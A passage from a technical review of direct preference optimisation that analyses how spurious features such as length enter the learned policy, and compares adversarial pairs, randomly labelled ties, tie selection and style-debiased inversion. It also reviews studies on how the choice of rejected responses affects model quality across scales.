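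Averaged over the data, the gradient is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\beta\,\theta\cdot d)\,d]$. The sigmoid rules out an exact solution, but when the scaled margin $\beta m$ is small, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\beta m$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]$$

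where $\mu$ lists the mean feature differences and $\Sigma$ holds the average products of those differences. The gradient is zero at

$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight works out as

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the bias has the same sign as the numerator. The numerator's first term is the effect of a mean difference. If chosen responses are longer on average, $\mu_s$ is positive and increases the weight on length. The second term is leakage, which occurs when the spurious difference correlates with the core difference. Leakage can produce a bias even when $\mu_s$ is zero.

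On the first step, $\theta$ is zero and the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, so training immediately moves the weight of every spurious feature whose mean differs between chosen and rejected responses. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, saw a similar effect in language models that recommend products. After DPO, the models recommended popular items more often and obscure ones less often.

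Adding more pairs from the same source does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise. The bias may be harmless as long as longer answers are still better, but it makes the policy less accurate on prompts where that pattern disappears or reverses.

### Balancing the means

The formula applies directly to a mixture, since $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the whole are weighted averages of their values for clean and adversarial pairs. As a worked illustration with invented numbers, measure length in hundreds of tokens. Suppose chosen responses are on average 0.6 longer than rejected ones in clean pairs and 1.0 shorter in adversarial pairs. The mean difference in the mixture is

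$$\mu_s(\lambda) = 0.6\,(1-\lambda) - 1.0\,\lambda = 0.6 - 1.6\,\lambda.$$

The mean length difference between chosen and rejected responses is zero at $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it is +0.28, so training still pushes the policy toward longer answers, but less than half as strongly as with clean pairs alone. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it is −0.36, so training pushes the policy toward shorter answers. If the mean difference is $+a$ for clean pairs and $-b$ for adversarial pairs, the two cancel at $\lambda = a/(a+b)$.

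Developers can calculate this weight before training by measuring response lengths, but it is specific to length. Suppose chosen responses also contain an average of 0.2 more bullet points than rejected ones in clean pairs and 0.5 more in adversarial pairs. Both differences are positive, so no mixture weight cancels them, and raising $\lambda$ to correct the length bias strengthens the preference for bullet points. A single mixture weight can balance every surface feature only if the generator reverses them all in the same proportion.

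### Why a zero mean is not enough

Even for a single feature, cancelling the mean can leave a bias. Take

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.5\\0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.57\\-0.29\end{pmatrix}.$$

Although chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, the policy has learned to prefer short answers, with a weight on length of −0.29 times $2/\beta$.

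For small $z$, the loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ is approximately $(z-2)^2/8$ plus a constant, so the simplified training pushes every pair toward a scaled margin of 2. Pairs with a large core difference overshoot that target. The positive 0.5 in $\Sigma$ means that the chosen response tends to be longer in those pairs, so a negative weight on length brings their margins back toward 2.

The bias disappears when $\mu_s = \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c/\Sigma_{cc}$, which is 0.25 here. If better answers tend to be longer, chosen responses should be somewhat longer on average than rejected ones, and making the average lengths equal teaches the policy to prefer short answers.

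This also limits how much the theory predicts about ordinary preference data. Moya and colleagues prove that a mean difference or a correlation "generically" produces a spurious weight, meaning that it does so except when the two terms cancel. They cancel, for example, when people choose by core features alone, as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the feature differences are Gaussian, because $\mu$ is then proportional to $\Sigma$ times the true weights. In that case the spurious weight is zero however closely length correlates with quality, and a bias needs some other cause, such as judges who like long answers.

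Adversarial pairs are one such cause, because the label records how a response was made and nobody chose between the two. Mixing can even create a correlation that neither kind of pair contains. To see this, keep the length differences from the illustration and suppose that the core difference averages 1 in clean pairs and 0.4 in adversarial ones, whose errors are subtler. Within each kind, let both differences vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives these weights, in units of $2/\beta$:

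| $\lambda$ | Mean length difference | Core weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.60 | 0.42 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | +0.28 | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| 0.28 | +0.15 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 0.375 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | 0.43 | −0.21 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.19 | −0.46 |

The length bias disappears at $\lambda$ of about 0.28 instead of 0.375 because the core and length differences are correlated in the pooled data. Clean pairs combine large core differences with longer chosen responses, and adversarial pairs combine small core differences with shorter ones. The error has a fairly small effect here, since any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.375 removes roughly three-quarters or more of the original bias. Training on adversarial pairs alone is much worse. It reverses the length bias, makes it almost twice as large as the original, and reduces the core weight by more than half.

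A generator can also match the lengths of the two responses in a pair, as in the coat problem. Such pairs don't directly raise or lower the length weight. They can reduce it only indirectly, by raising the core weight, which leaves less for length to explain.

### Ties with random labels

Balancing one bias against another requires getting the proportions right. Moya and colleagues instead propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. They decide by coin toss which response to mark as chosen and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

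Consider a tie with feature difference $d$ and margin $m$, and average the gradient over both possible labels. The result is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta m}{2}\right) d.$$

On the first step the margin $m$ is zero, so ties have no effect on average. If the policy later comes to favour longer or shorter responses, $m$ moves away from zero and training on ties pushes the length weight back, more strongly as the preference grows, up to a limit. An adversarial pair with a longer rejected response pushes the policy toward shorter responses from the first step, even if the policy has no length bias.

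In the linear model, ties add to $\Sigma_{ss}$ and contribute nothing to $\mu$. When spurious features are uncorrelated and equally variable, Moya and colleagues show that ties shrink the spurious weights to at most a fraction

$$\frac{(1-t)\,v}{(1-t)\,v + t\,v_{\text{tie}}}$$

of their original size, where $t$ is the share of ties in the training data, $v$ is the mean squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and $v_{\text{tie}}$ is the same quantity in ties. With a quarter of the data as ties, the fraction is 0.75 if ties differ as much as ordinary pairs do, and 0.375 if $v_{\text{tie}}$ is five times as large. Ties with a strong contrast therefore do much more than mild ones. The result needs an extra condition, which rules out sets of ties that change the correlations in a way that strengthens the pull toward spurious features. The condition holds automatically if core and spurious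 differences have zero average product.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on three kinds of test data.

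| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

Ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on familiar data. However, the lowest score in the second row is in the middle column, whereas a remaining bias toward the spurious attributes should make the reversed test the hardest, and an overcorrected bias should make the familiar one the hardest. The test sets probably differ in difficulty for some other reason, so the scores do not show how much of the bias is left. Ties also made up a large share of the training mixture, 70 per cent, and Moya and colleagues had not optimised this value.

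Ties may do more harm when the model has to write text instead of picking between two options. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. They avoided this by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with versions that give a tie its own probability. The hotel test would not have detected a loss of writing quality.

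The coin toss is essential because always labelling ties in one direction introduces a bias. In an adversarial pair, a false negative that is as good as the chosen response and differs only in style is a tie, but the recipe always labels it against the generator. Such pairs waste training steps and also train the policy to avoid the generator's style.

Somebody also has to establish that two responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post that introduces the paper, described a developer with two measures of quality, one cheap and one more careful, whose errors are correlated. Ties chosen with the careful measure reduce the policy's reliance on features that only the cheap measure rewards. The person who replied to the comment accepted that these ties cannot improve the policy beyond what the careful measure can detect.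 If both measures favour confident wording, a pair in which one response is more confident and the other more accurate could pass as a tie.

When developers know which feature is spurious, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as verbosity or formatting, Moya and colleagues suggest changing each one while preserving the content. If they have no suspicions, Moya and colleagues suggest building tie-like pairs from responses to different prompts, which vary many features at once. They describe constructing pairs automatically as an open problem.

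### Choosing which ties to train on

Many ties have little effect on training. If the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward, the tanh factor is zero and the tie changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

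They derive two scores. The more precise one, influence, estimates how much adding a small amount of a tie would reduce the policy's total reliance on spurious features once the other weights have readjusted. It can be negative, because reducing reliance on one spurious feature may increase reliance on another. Calculating influence requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which take a lot of computation for a language model. The other score, the absolute margin on the tie, takes less computation because it requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses. Under a Gaussian assumption about how ties differ, choosing the ties with the largest margins is the best way to select them using margins alone, at least when adding small amounts.

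In simulations that match the linear model, the influence score correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8 per cent of cases. One hundred ties chosen by margin worked as well as about 300 chosen at random.

The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, reversing the spurious correlation at test time. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie paired the better hotel's profile with a copy whose seven spurious fields came from another hotel. The other task used pairs of safe and unsafe responses with emojis inserted. The safe response usually had more emojis than the unsafe one during training and fewer during testing. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response stripped of emojis.

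| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Selecting ties by margin beat choosing them at random at every budget smaller than the full pool. On hotels, 300 ties selected by margin did better than 750 random ones. The gain necessarily shrank as the budget approached the full pool, where both methods use the same ties. The compute-heavy influence score was no better than the margin on hotels and slightly worse on emojis.

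These results show that choosing ties well reduces the amount of training data needed when suitable ties are available. They provide less evidence about biases that nobody has identified, because both tasks used planted features and ties that changed exactly those features. The developer also still has to decide how many ties to use.

### Inverting pairs that differ only in style

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) work with style-only pairs already in the data. They teach a model new facts by training it on texts about them, then apply DPO to help it recall the facts. The chosen response is the correct answer from a question set, and the rejected response is the model's own answer to the same question.

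About two-thirds of these rejected responses were factually correct, which makes them false negatives in the terms used for adversarial pairs. They differed from the chosen answers in length, format and wording, so ordinary DPO lowered the probability of correct knowledge along with that of the rejected style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara have a language model judge whether each rejected response is right, giving a score from 0 to 1. For simple facts the judge compares the two responses. For questions about motives or causes it also sees the source document, because a correct answer may give different reasons from the reference answer. Pairs that score below 0.5 keep their labels. On the others, training runs in reverse, toward the model's own answer and away from the reference answer, with a weight of

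$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected response is wrong. With $p$ at one-third, $w$ is 0.5. This weight always gives the two groups the same total weight, which corresponds to a mixture weight of 0.5 in the formula $a/(a+b)$ with $a$ and $b$ equal.

They prove that the style parts of the gradient then cancel on the first step. If there are $N$ pairs, the factual ones contribute $Np$ units of style gradient and the inverted ones $-wN(1-p)$, which add up to zero. The proof needs two assumptions:

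1. The margin is approximately the sum of a factual part and a style part.
2. The style part is the same in every pair.

The second assumption is plausible here because all the chosen answers follow one template and one model wrote all the rejected ones. It would be much less plausible for a mixture of human answers, where the longer response may be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others.

The cancellation does not last. As the policy learns the facts, the gradient scale of the factual pairs falls. Training can satisfy the inverted pairs only by changing the policy's style, so their gradient scale falls less and the net update turns against the style of the reference answers. In the linear model this appears as leakage, because style and factual differences still occur together in the factual pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara try to stay near the starting point by averaging over many pairs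 at each step and limiting training.

The loss used in training has further safeguards. It gives more weight to pairs on which the judge is confident, and it penalises any drop in the probability of the model's own correct answers below where it was at the start. It also leaves out the marker that ends a response, because inversion otherwise made that marker less probable after the reference answers, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly.

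On questions about long stories, the new method improved accuracy, but ordinary DPO with the same chosen answers did not. Further training on texts would have needed a few dozen times as many tokens to produce the same gain. On a test of facts that change over time, the model scored 0.982 overall and gave the old or new fact according to the period in the question. Models edited with older methods, which change parameters directly, recalled the old fact in about 2 per cent of cases, or 20 to 30 per cent with a modification designed for this problem, though under a different test procedure.

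The accuracy gains suggest that DPO should not push down correct answers. They are weaker evidence that the model relies less on style, since it could recall more facts just because training had stopped suppressing them. A test of whether the cancellation itself matters would need to measure style, for example by checking whether the model still favours the template's length when both answers are correct.

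### The interventions on the same data

The next table uses the linear model to compare these methods. It starts from the clean pairs of the earlier illustration and gives half of the total loss weight to an added group. The adversarial pairs with longer rejected responses also come from that illustration. Matched adversarial pairs always have a core difference of 0.5 and no length difference. Ties and style-only pairs have no core difference, and their lengths differ about as much as in clean pairs. Weights are again in units of $2/\beta$.

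| Added pairs | Core weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | +0.25 |
| Adversarial, rejected response longer | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Adversarial, lengths matched | 0.62 | +0.17 |
| Ties with random labels | 0.46 | +0.12 |
| Style-only pairs with their usual labels | 0.39 | +0.35 |
| Style-only pairs, inverted | 0.54 | −0.12 |

Ties reduce the bias by about half without changing its direction. Matched adversarial pairs reduce it less but raise the core weight the most, which is their purpose. The two methods could reasonably be combined, using adversarial pairs to teach the distinction that matters and ties to reduce reliance on whatever surface pattern the generator introduces. Inversion cancels the mean and overshoots through leakage, which is tolerable if training stops early. It is still far better than leaving the labels unchanged, which strengthens the original bias.

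The exact values depend on the invented inputs, but the difference in risk does not. Inverted pairs and adversarial pairs with longer rejected responses both counter one bias with another, so either can overcorrect. Ties with random labels avoid this in the simplest case, but they use training steps that teach the model nothing about quality.

Zhao and colleagues change the loss but not the data. Their method groups training examples by similarity, treats each group as a different setting, and penalises the policy for behaving differently between groups. It improved their recommendation scores by an average of 17 per cent when conditions changed between training and testing. Nobody has to name the spurious feature, but the groups must differ in how that feature relates to the chosen response. If the chosen response is longer in every group, the penalty can't reduce the policy's reliance on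 length.

### Where the linear theory stops holding

The derivation depends on replacing the sigmoid with a straight line. Moya and colleagues put the error below 0.02 when the scaled margin $\beta m$ is between −1 and 1, and below 0.12 when it is between −2 and 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin reaches 1 when $m$ is only 10, so ordinary DPO can leave the narrower range early in training.

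The solution can also fall outside the range where it is valid. Substituting it back gives an average scaled margin of $2\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which is small only if the features predict the labels poorly. For the clean pairs in the illustration, it is 1.15. The weights in the tables therefore indicate direction more reliably than size, and the exact point at which the bias disappears could also shift.

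Moya and colleagues checked this with three simulated datasets. In the simplest, the scaled margins stayed below 1 and the trained weights approached the predicted ones. In the second, core and spurious features were correlated and the simulated judges used only the core ones. The margins exceeded 1, and the spurious weights ended higher than predicted. In the third, the judges also responded to spurious features, and the margins were larger still. Rescaling the prediction for this dataset to account for the flattening of the sigmoid made it agree with the trained weights.

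No such correction exists for a neural network, which builds its own features and changes them during training. When Moya and colleagues hid the core and spurious features behind a random nonlinear transformation, only the general pattern held. Ties considerably reduced the network's reliance on the spurious features, but much of it remained. When the spurious correlation was reversed, a network trained on ordinary pairs was right about 25 per cent of the time, and one trained with ties as a quarter of its data was right about 70 per cent of the time. With ties, accuracy still fell by about 45 points when the spurious features opposed the right answer instead of supporting it, compared with 70 points without ties.

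Language models depart from the theory in other ways too. The linear model has a single weight for length, while a real policy may favour long essays and short answers to sums, and an average over all prompts would hide both preferences. Changing one surface feature often changes others, so a true tie may be hard to make, because a shorter version of a careful explanation usually leaves something out. The formula also predicts only the margin and not likelihood displacement, so a mixture could remove the length bias exactly and still lower the probability of the good answers.

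## Whether harder rejected responses make a better model

A policy that relies less on length may not give better answers. Researchers disagree about how much the rejected response affects answer quality. Pan and colleagues argue that the policy's quality depends mostly on the chosen response. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that poorly selected rejected responses can remove most of the benefit of DPO.

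### The argument for the chosen response

Suppose that for each prompt the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Under this formula, DPO starts from the reference model and favours responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its reference probability multiplied by about 1,000 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the policy imitates the chosen responses.

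They infer that the quality of rejected responses often matters little. Two sets of rejected responses can differ greatly in regions where chosen responses are very rare, and the ratio may be small there for both.

The formula gives no extra weight to the chosen side, since halving the numerator has the same effect as doubling the denominator. It applies only if every response has some chance of appearing on both sides. If all the rejected answers to the coat problem resemble "Coats are warm and come in many colours", the £80 answer appears on neither side. The ratio is then zero over zero, so the theorem gives no prediction for that answer. An adversarial pair that rejects the £80 answer makes the ratio zero. Adversarial pairs are meant for this situation, but the argument about regions of low $\pi_w$ doesn't cover it.

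Their second argument concerns online DPO, where the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a fresh rejected response at each step. When the scaled margin is small, the gradient scale is close to one half for every pair. The average push away from the rejected responses is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

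The terms for the rejected responses cancel to first order, which leaves supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a small penalty for drifting from the reference model.

This holds only if the recipe uses every response the policy writes as a rejected response. If it uses only the wrong ones, the average becomes $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{wrong}\mid x)$, and training directly lowers the policy's total probability of being wrong. The gradients also don't cancel when a separate generator writes the rejected responses, because those responses are not samples from the policy.

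### Varying one side at a time

Pan and colleagues tested these ideas on an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five responses from several sources and ranked them with a reward model. Before DPO, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and an accuracy of 76.8 per cent on GSM8K.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) |
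|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Second | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Best | Third | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Second | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Third | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Changing the chosen response moves the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moves it by only 2.9. Harder rejected responses give slightly worse results. On GSM8K, however, changing either response moves the score by 1.8 points, so the evidence that the chosen response matters more comes mostly from judged chat answers.

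A further experiment separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points to the win rate when the gap was held roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

Online DPO had a win rate of 37.6 per cent, close to the 35.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, as the second argument predicts. The best-versus-worst row above uses the same chosen responses as online DPO, but trains ordinary DPO with the worst responses as rejected. It scored 62.2 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 58.0 for online DPO, and 77.4 compared with 74.5 on instruction following. Because the chosen responses were the same, the rejected ones most likely produced these differences.

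Another result in the same paper fits its thesis even less well. For 10 per cent of the prompts, the researchers had the policy write eight responses and put the highest-scoring one into the pair. The win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent, and raising the share to 20 per cent gave 39.2. The main text describes these additions as rejected responses. If so, replacing a tenth of the rejected responses had more effect than the whole range in the table, and the additions were hard negatives mixed with ordinary pairs at a $\lambda$ of about 0.1. But under the printed procedure, a new response can also replace the chosen one when it scores higher, so the gain may have come from changes to either the chosen or the rejected responses.

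### Learning from weak chosen responses

DPO can improve a policy even when the chosen responses come from a model that is only about as capable as the policy, which suggests that the chosen responses don't set a ceiling. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on chosen responses from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which rely on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

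Supervised training on the weak chosen responses in a set of pairs from older models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

In their toy experiment, a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response wrote 4.4 after supervised training on responses with three. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three, it wrote 6.1. DPO extrapolates along the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, as the exponent $1/\beta$ in the theorem allows, so a policy can go well beyond its chosen responses, which can make it better or worse.

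Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Better chosen responses still helped, but the benefit levelled off once they were about as good as the policy's own. Scores also rose as the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses widened, until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then stayed flat. Only two pairings made the policy worse. Both had narrow gaps between strong models, with the 72-billion-parameter model's responses chosen over those of the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. In those runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

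Developers seem to have concluded that an easy rejected response is good enough. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered every score, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in maths and code. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) pairs the highest-scoring candidate response with the lowest.

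### Two standard deviations below the mean

Xiao and colleagues question the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. It works well with five samples per prompt, but when they drew more samples, the trained models stopped improving or got worse.

To find out why, they had the policy write 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. The scores for one prompt roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked the lowest-scoring response, the highest, and the ones closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They then trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions, for a total of 84 runs.

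Pairing a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 23.75 to 48.18 per cent, while pairing the best and worst of five responses raised it to 45.23 per cent.

| Rejected response | Win rate (%), chosen = highest of 400 | Win rate (%), chosen = $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |
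| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

The best rejected response is therefore much nearer the worst than the hardest, though it is not the worst. About 2.3 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie below $\mu-2\sigma$, so only about nine of the 400 responses score lower.

The exact position probably matters less than the paper suggests. In the first column, the three scores from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ are within a point of each other, which is too small a difference to distinguish them on 805 prompts. For everyday use, Xiao and colleagues recommend the lowest of five random samples in place of $\mu-2\sigma$. The lowest of five normal draws averages about $\mu-1.2\sigma$, but it still works, as expected if scores are nearly flat between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$.

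The advantage over a well-tuned baseline is also small. The final recipe scored 49.1 per cent with 400 samples, compared with an earlier published score of 48.2 per cent for the same model using the best and worst of only five samples.

The fall at the bottom end is larger and harder to explain. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to outliers. In their supporting derivation, the learning signal fades as the reward gap widens, but they use the reward model's scores in place of DPO's implicit rewards, and DPO does not use those scores. Another possibility, which they do not test, is that the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is often broken text, such as a loop or a fragment, which the policy can learn to avoid without learning anything about quality.

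### Whether the findings conflict

Harder rejected responses mostly don't make a better model. Both groups found that improving the chosen response helps. Pan and colleagues found that the rejected response matters little, and Xiao and colleagues' curve agrees, as it is nearly flat over a wide middle range. Pan and colleagues had only five responses per prompt, so they never reached the extreme bottom of the distribution. Their second-ranked response still scored clearly below the best on average, so they probably didn't reach the steep part at the top either.

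Neither study tested adversarial pairs, because researchers use "hard" for at least three different properties: a high score from a judge or reward model, a high probability under the policy, and a small difference from the chosen response. Four rejected answers to the coat problem show how a response can have some of these properties without the others (the entries are expectations, not measurements).

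| Rejected answer | Judge's score | Probability under the policy | Difference from the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked argument for £80 | High if the judge misses the error | High if the policy tends to make this mistake | Moderate |
| The good answer with the final "£75" changed to "£57" | Low | Very low | Two characters |
| "Multiply £80 by 0.75 and then by 1.25, which gives £75" | High | High | Large |
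| "Coats are warm and come in many colours" | Low | Very low | Large |

The third answer is correct, which illustrates the problem with measuring hardness by reward. Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both use a reward model's score to measure quality on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. A rejected response at $\mu+2\sigma$ is therefore hard only in the sense that it is nearly as good as the chosen one. The poor results from training on such responses confirm that rejecting good responses does damage, but they don't show what happens when a rejected response scores just as high and is wrong.

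Tasks with checkable answers can separate the two. On these tasks, Di and colleagues' method, which uses convincing wrong answers, and Lu and colleagues' method, which uses near misses, both beat DPO trained with ordinary wrong answers.

However, Cai and colleagues, who also used only verified mistakes, found that harder rejected responses made a worse model when hardness was measured by probability. The policy's own mistakes, to which it assigns high probability, were the least useful. For each size of policy, the more probable a source's rejected programs were under the reference model, the worse the trained policy performed. The correlation was −0.97 for the seven-billion-parameter policy.

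These results can both be right. A separate generator may write mistakes that convince a judge but that the policy is unlikely to write. If so, both groups improved on ordinary wrong answers by using rejected responses that the policy was less likely to write. This is a guess, because nobody has varied how convincing a response is independently of how likely the policy is to write it. The earlier results on near-identical pairs suggest that pairs do harm when their hidden vectors in the model are similar, and that edit distance predicts little.

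Even with an answer key, a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the policy learned the intended distinction. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes training an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO on maths solutions from a four-billion-parameter model, using all four combinations of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy started at about 71.1 per cent and ended between 71.9 and 73.0 in every case, including when the policy was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the correctness of the final answer. A test of adversarial pairs therefore needs a control run with ordinary rejected responses, because almost any pairs might have raised the score.

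### The comparisons side by side

The baselines in the next table differ, so the gains can't be ranked. The row for a very small model comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026).

| Study | Model trained (parameters) | Rejected responses | Baseline | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 8 billion | Second-best of five | Worst of five, same chosen responses | −2.9, AlpacaEval 2 |
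| Xiao and colleagues | 8 billion | Two standard deviations below the mean | Lowest of 400, same chosen responses | +7.1, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Geng and colleagues | 8 billion | From a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Model before DPO | +6.2, 11 benchmarks |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 1.5 billion | From a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Model before DPO | +0.2, seven benchmarks |
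| Cai and colleagues | 14 billion | Wrong answers from a three-billion-parameter model | Wrong answers from the policy's original version | +3.1 code, +1.9 maths |
| Di and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Convincing wrong answers from a trained generator | Ordinary wrong answers | +0.9 to +5.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Near misses picked by a verifier | Random wrong answers | +1.6 to +3.0, maths |
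| Lahlou and colleagues | 11 billion | Correct steps with corrupted digits | Supervised fine-tuning | +3.5, GSM8K |

### How far the results extend to larger models

Cai and colleagues offer the best evidence on scale. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, holding the prompts, chosen responses and training budget fixed at each size. On code, models did better when the rejected responses were a smaller model's wrong programs than when they were the larger model's own, whether it wrote them before or after supervised training. This held for all 18 pairings of a larger and a smaller model. On maths, the best smaller model's wrong answers also gave better results at every size. Generating the rejected programs with a smaller model took between half and about a hundredth of the computing that the larger model's original version would have needed.

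In their controls, DPO with gibberish of matching length as the rejected response did about as well as further supervised training on the chosen responses at 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. So when the rejected response carries no information, DPO amounts to imitating the chosen one. Real wrong programs did better than gibberish at every size, usually by a few points at most, so the content of the rejected response also helps. Even wrong programs with their code tokens shuffled beat gibberish, by up to 0.73 points.

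This evidence supports using easy, verified rejected responses to train models with up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence for deliberately convincing ones comes from smaller models, and the largest in the table has eight billion parameters. The table's largest model trained with any adversarial recipe is Lahlou and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter Falcon, but its rejected steps were crude.

Results at one model size do not reliably predict results at another, even within the range that researchers have tested. Pairs from one stronger and one weaker model improved an eight-billion-parameter policy by several points. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports almost no gain from similar pairs at 1.5 billion parameters, where a preference set drawn from many sources produced a gain of 3.18 points. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model gained 0.5 to 0.7 points from single-source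 pairs. Factors other than size also matter. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from two search models of the same family lowered an eight-billion-parameter policy's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The failures with a single pair of models are a reason for concern about using one generator to write all the adversarial responses.

Convincing mistakes may or may not help train a much larger policy. A stronger policy may tell similar responses apart more easily, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. But a stronger policy also makes fewer of the mistakes that a small generator can write, so it may learn nothing new from the pairs.

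## Whether the bias is removed or replaced

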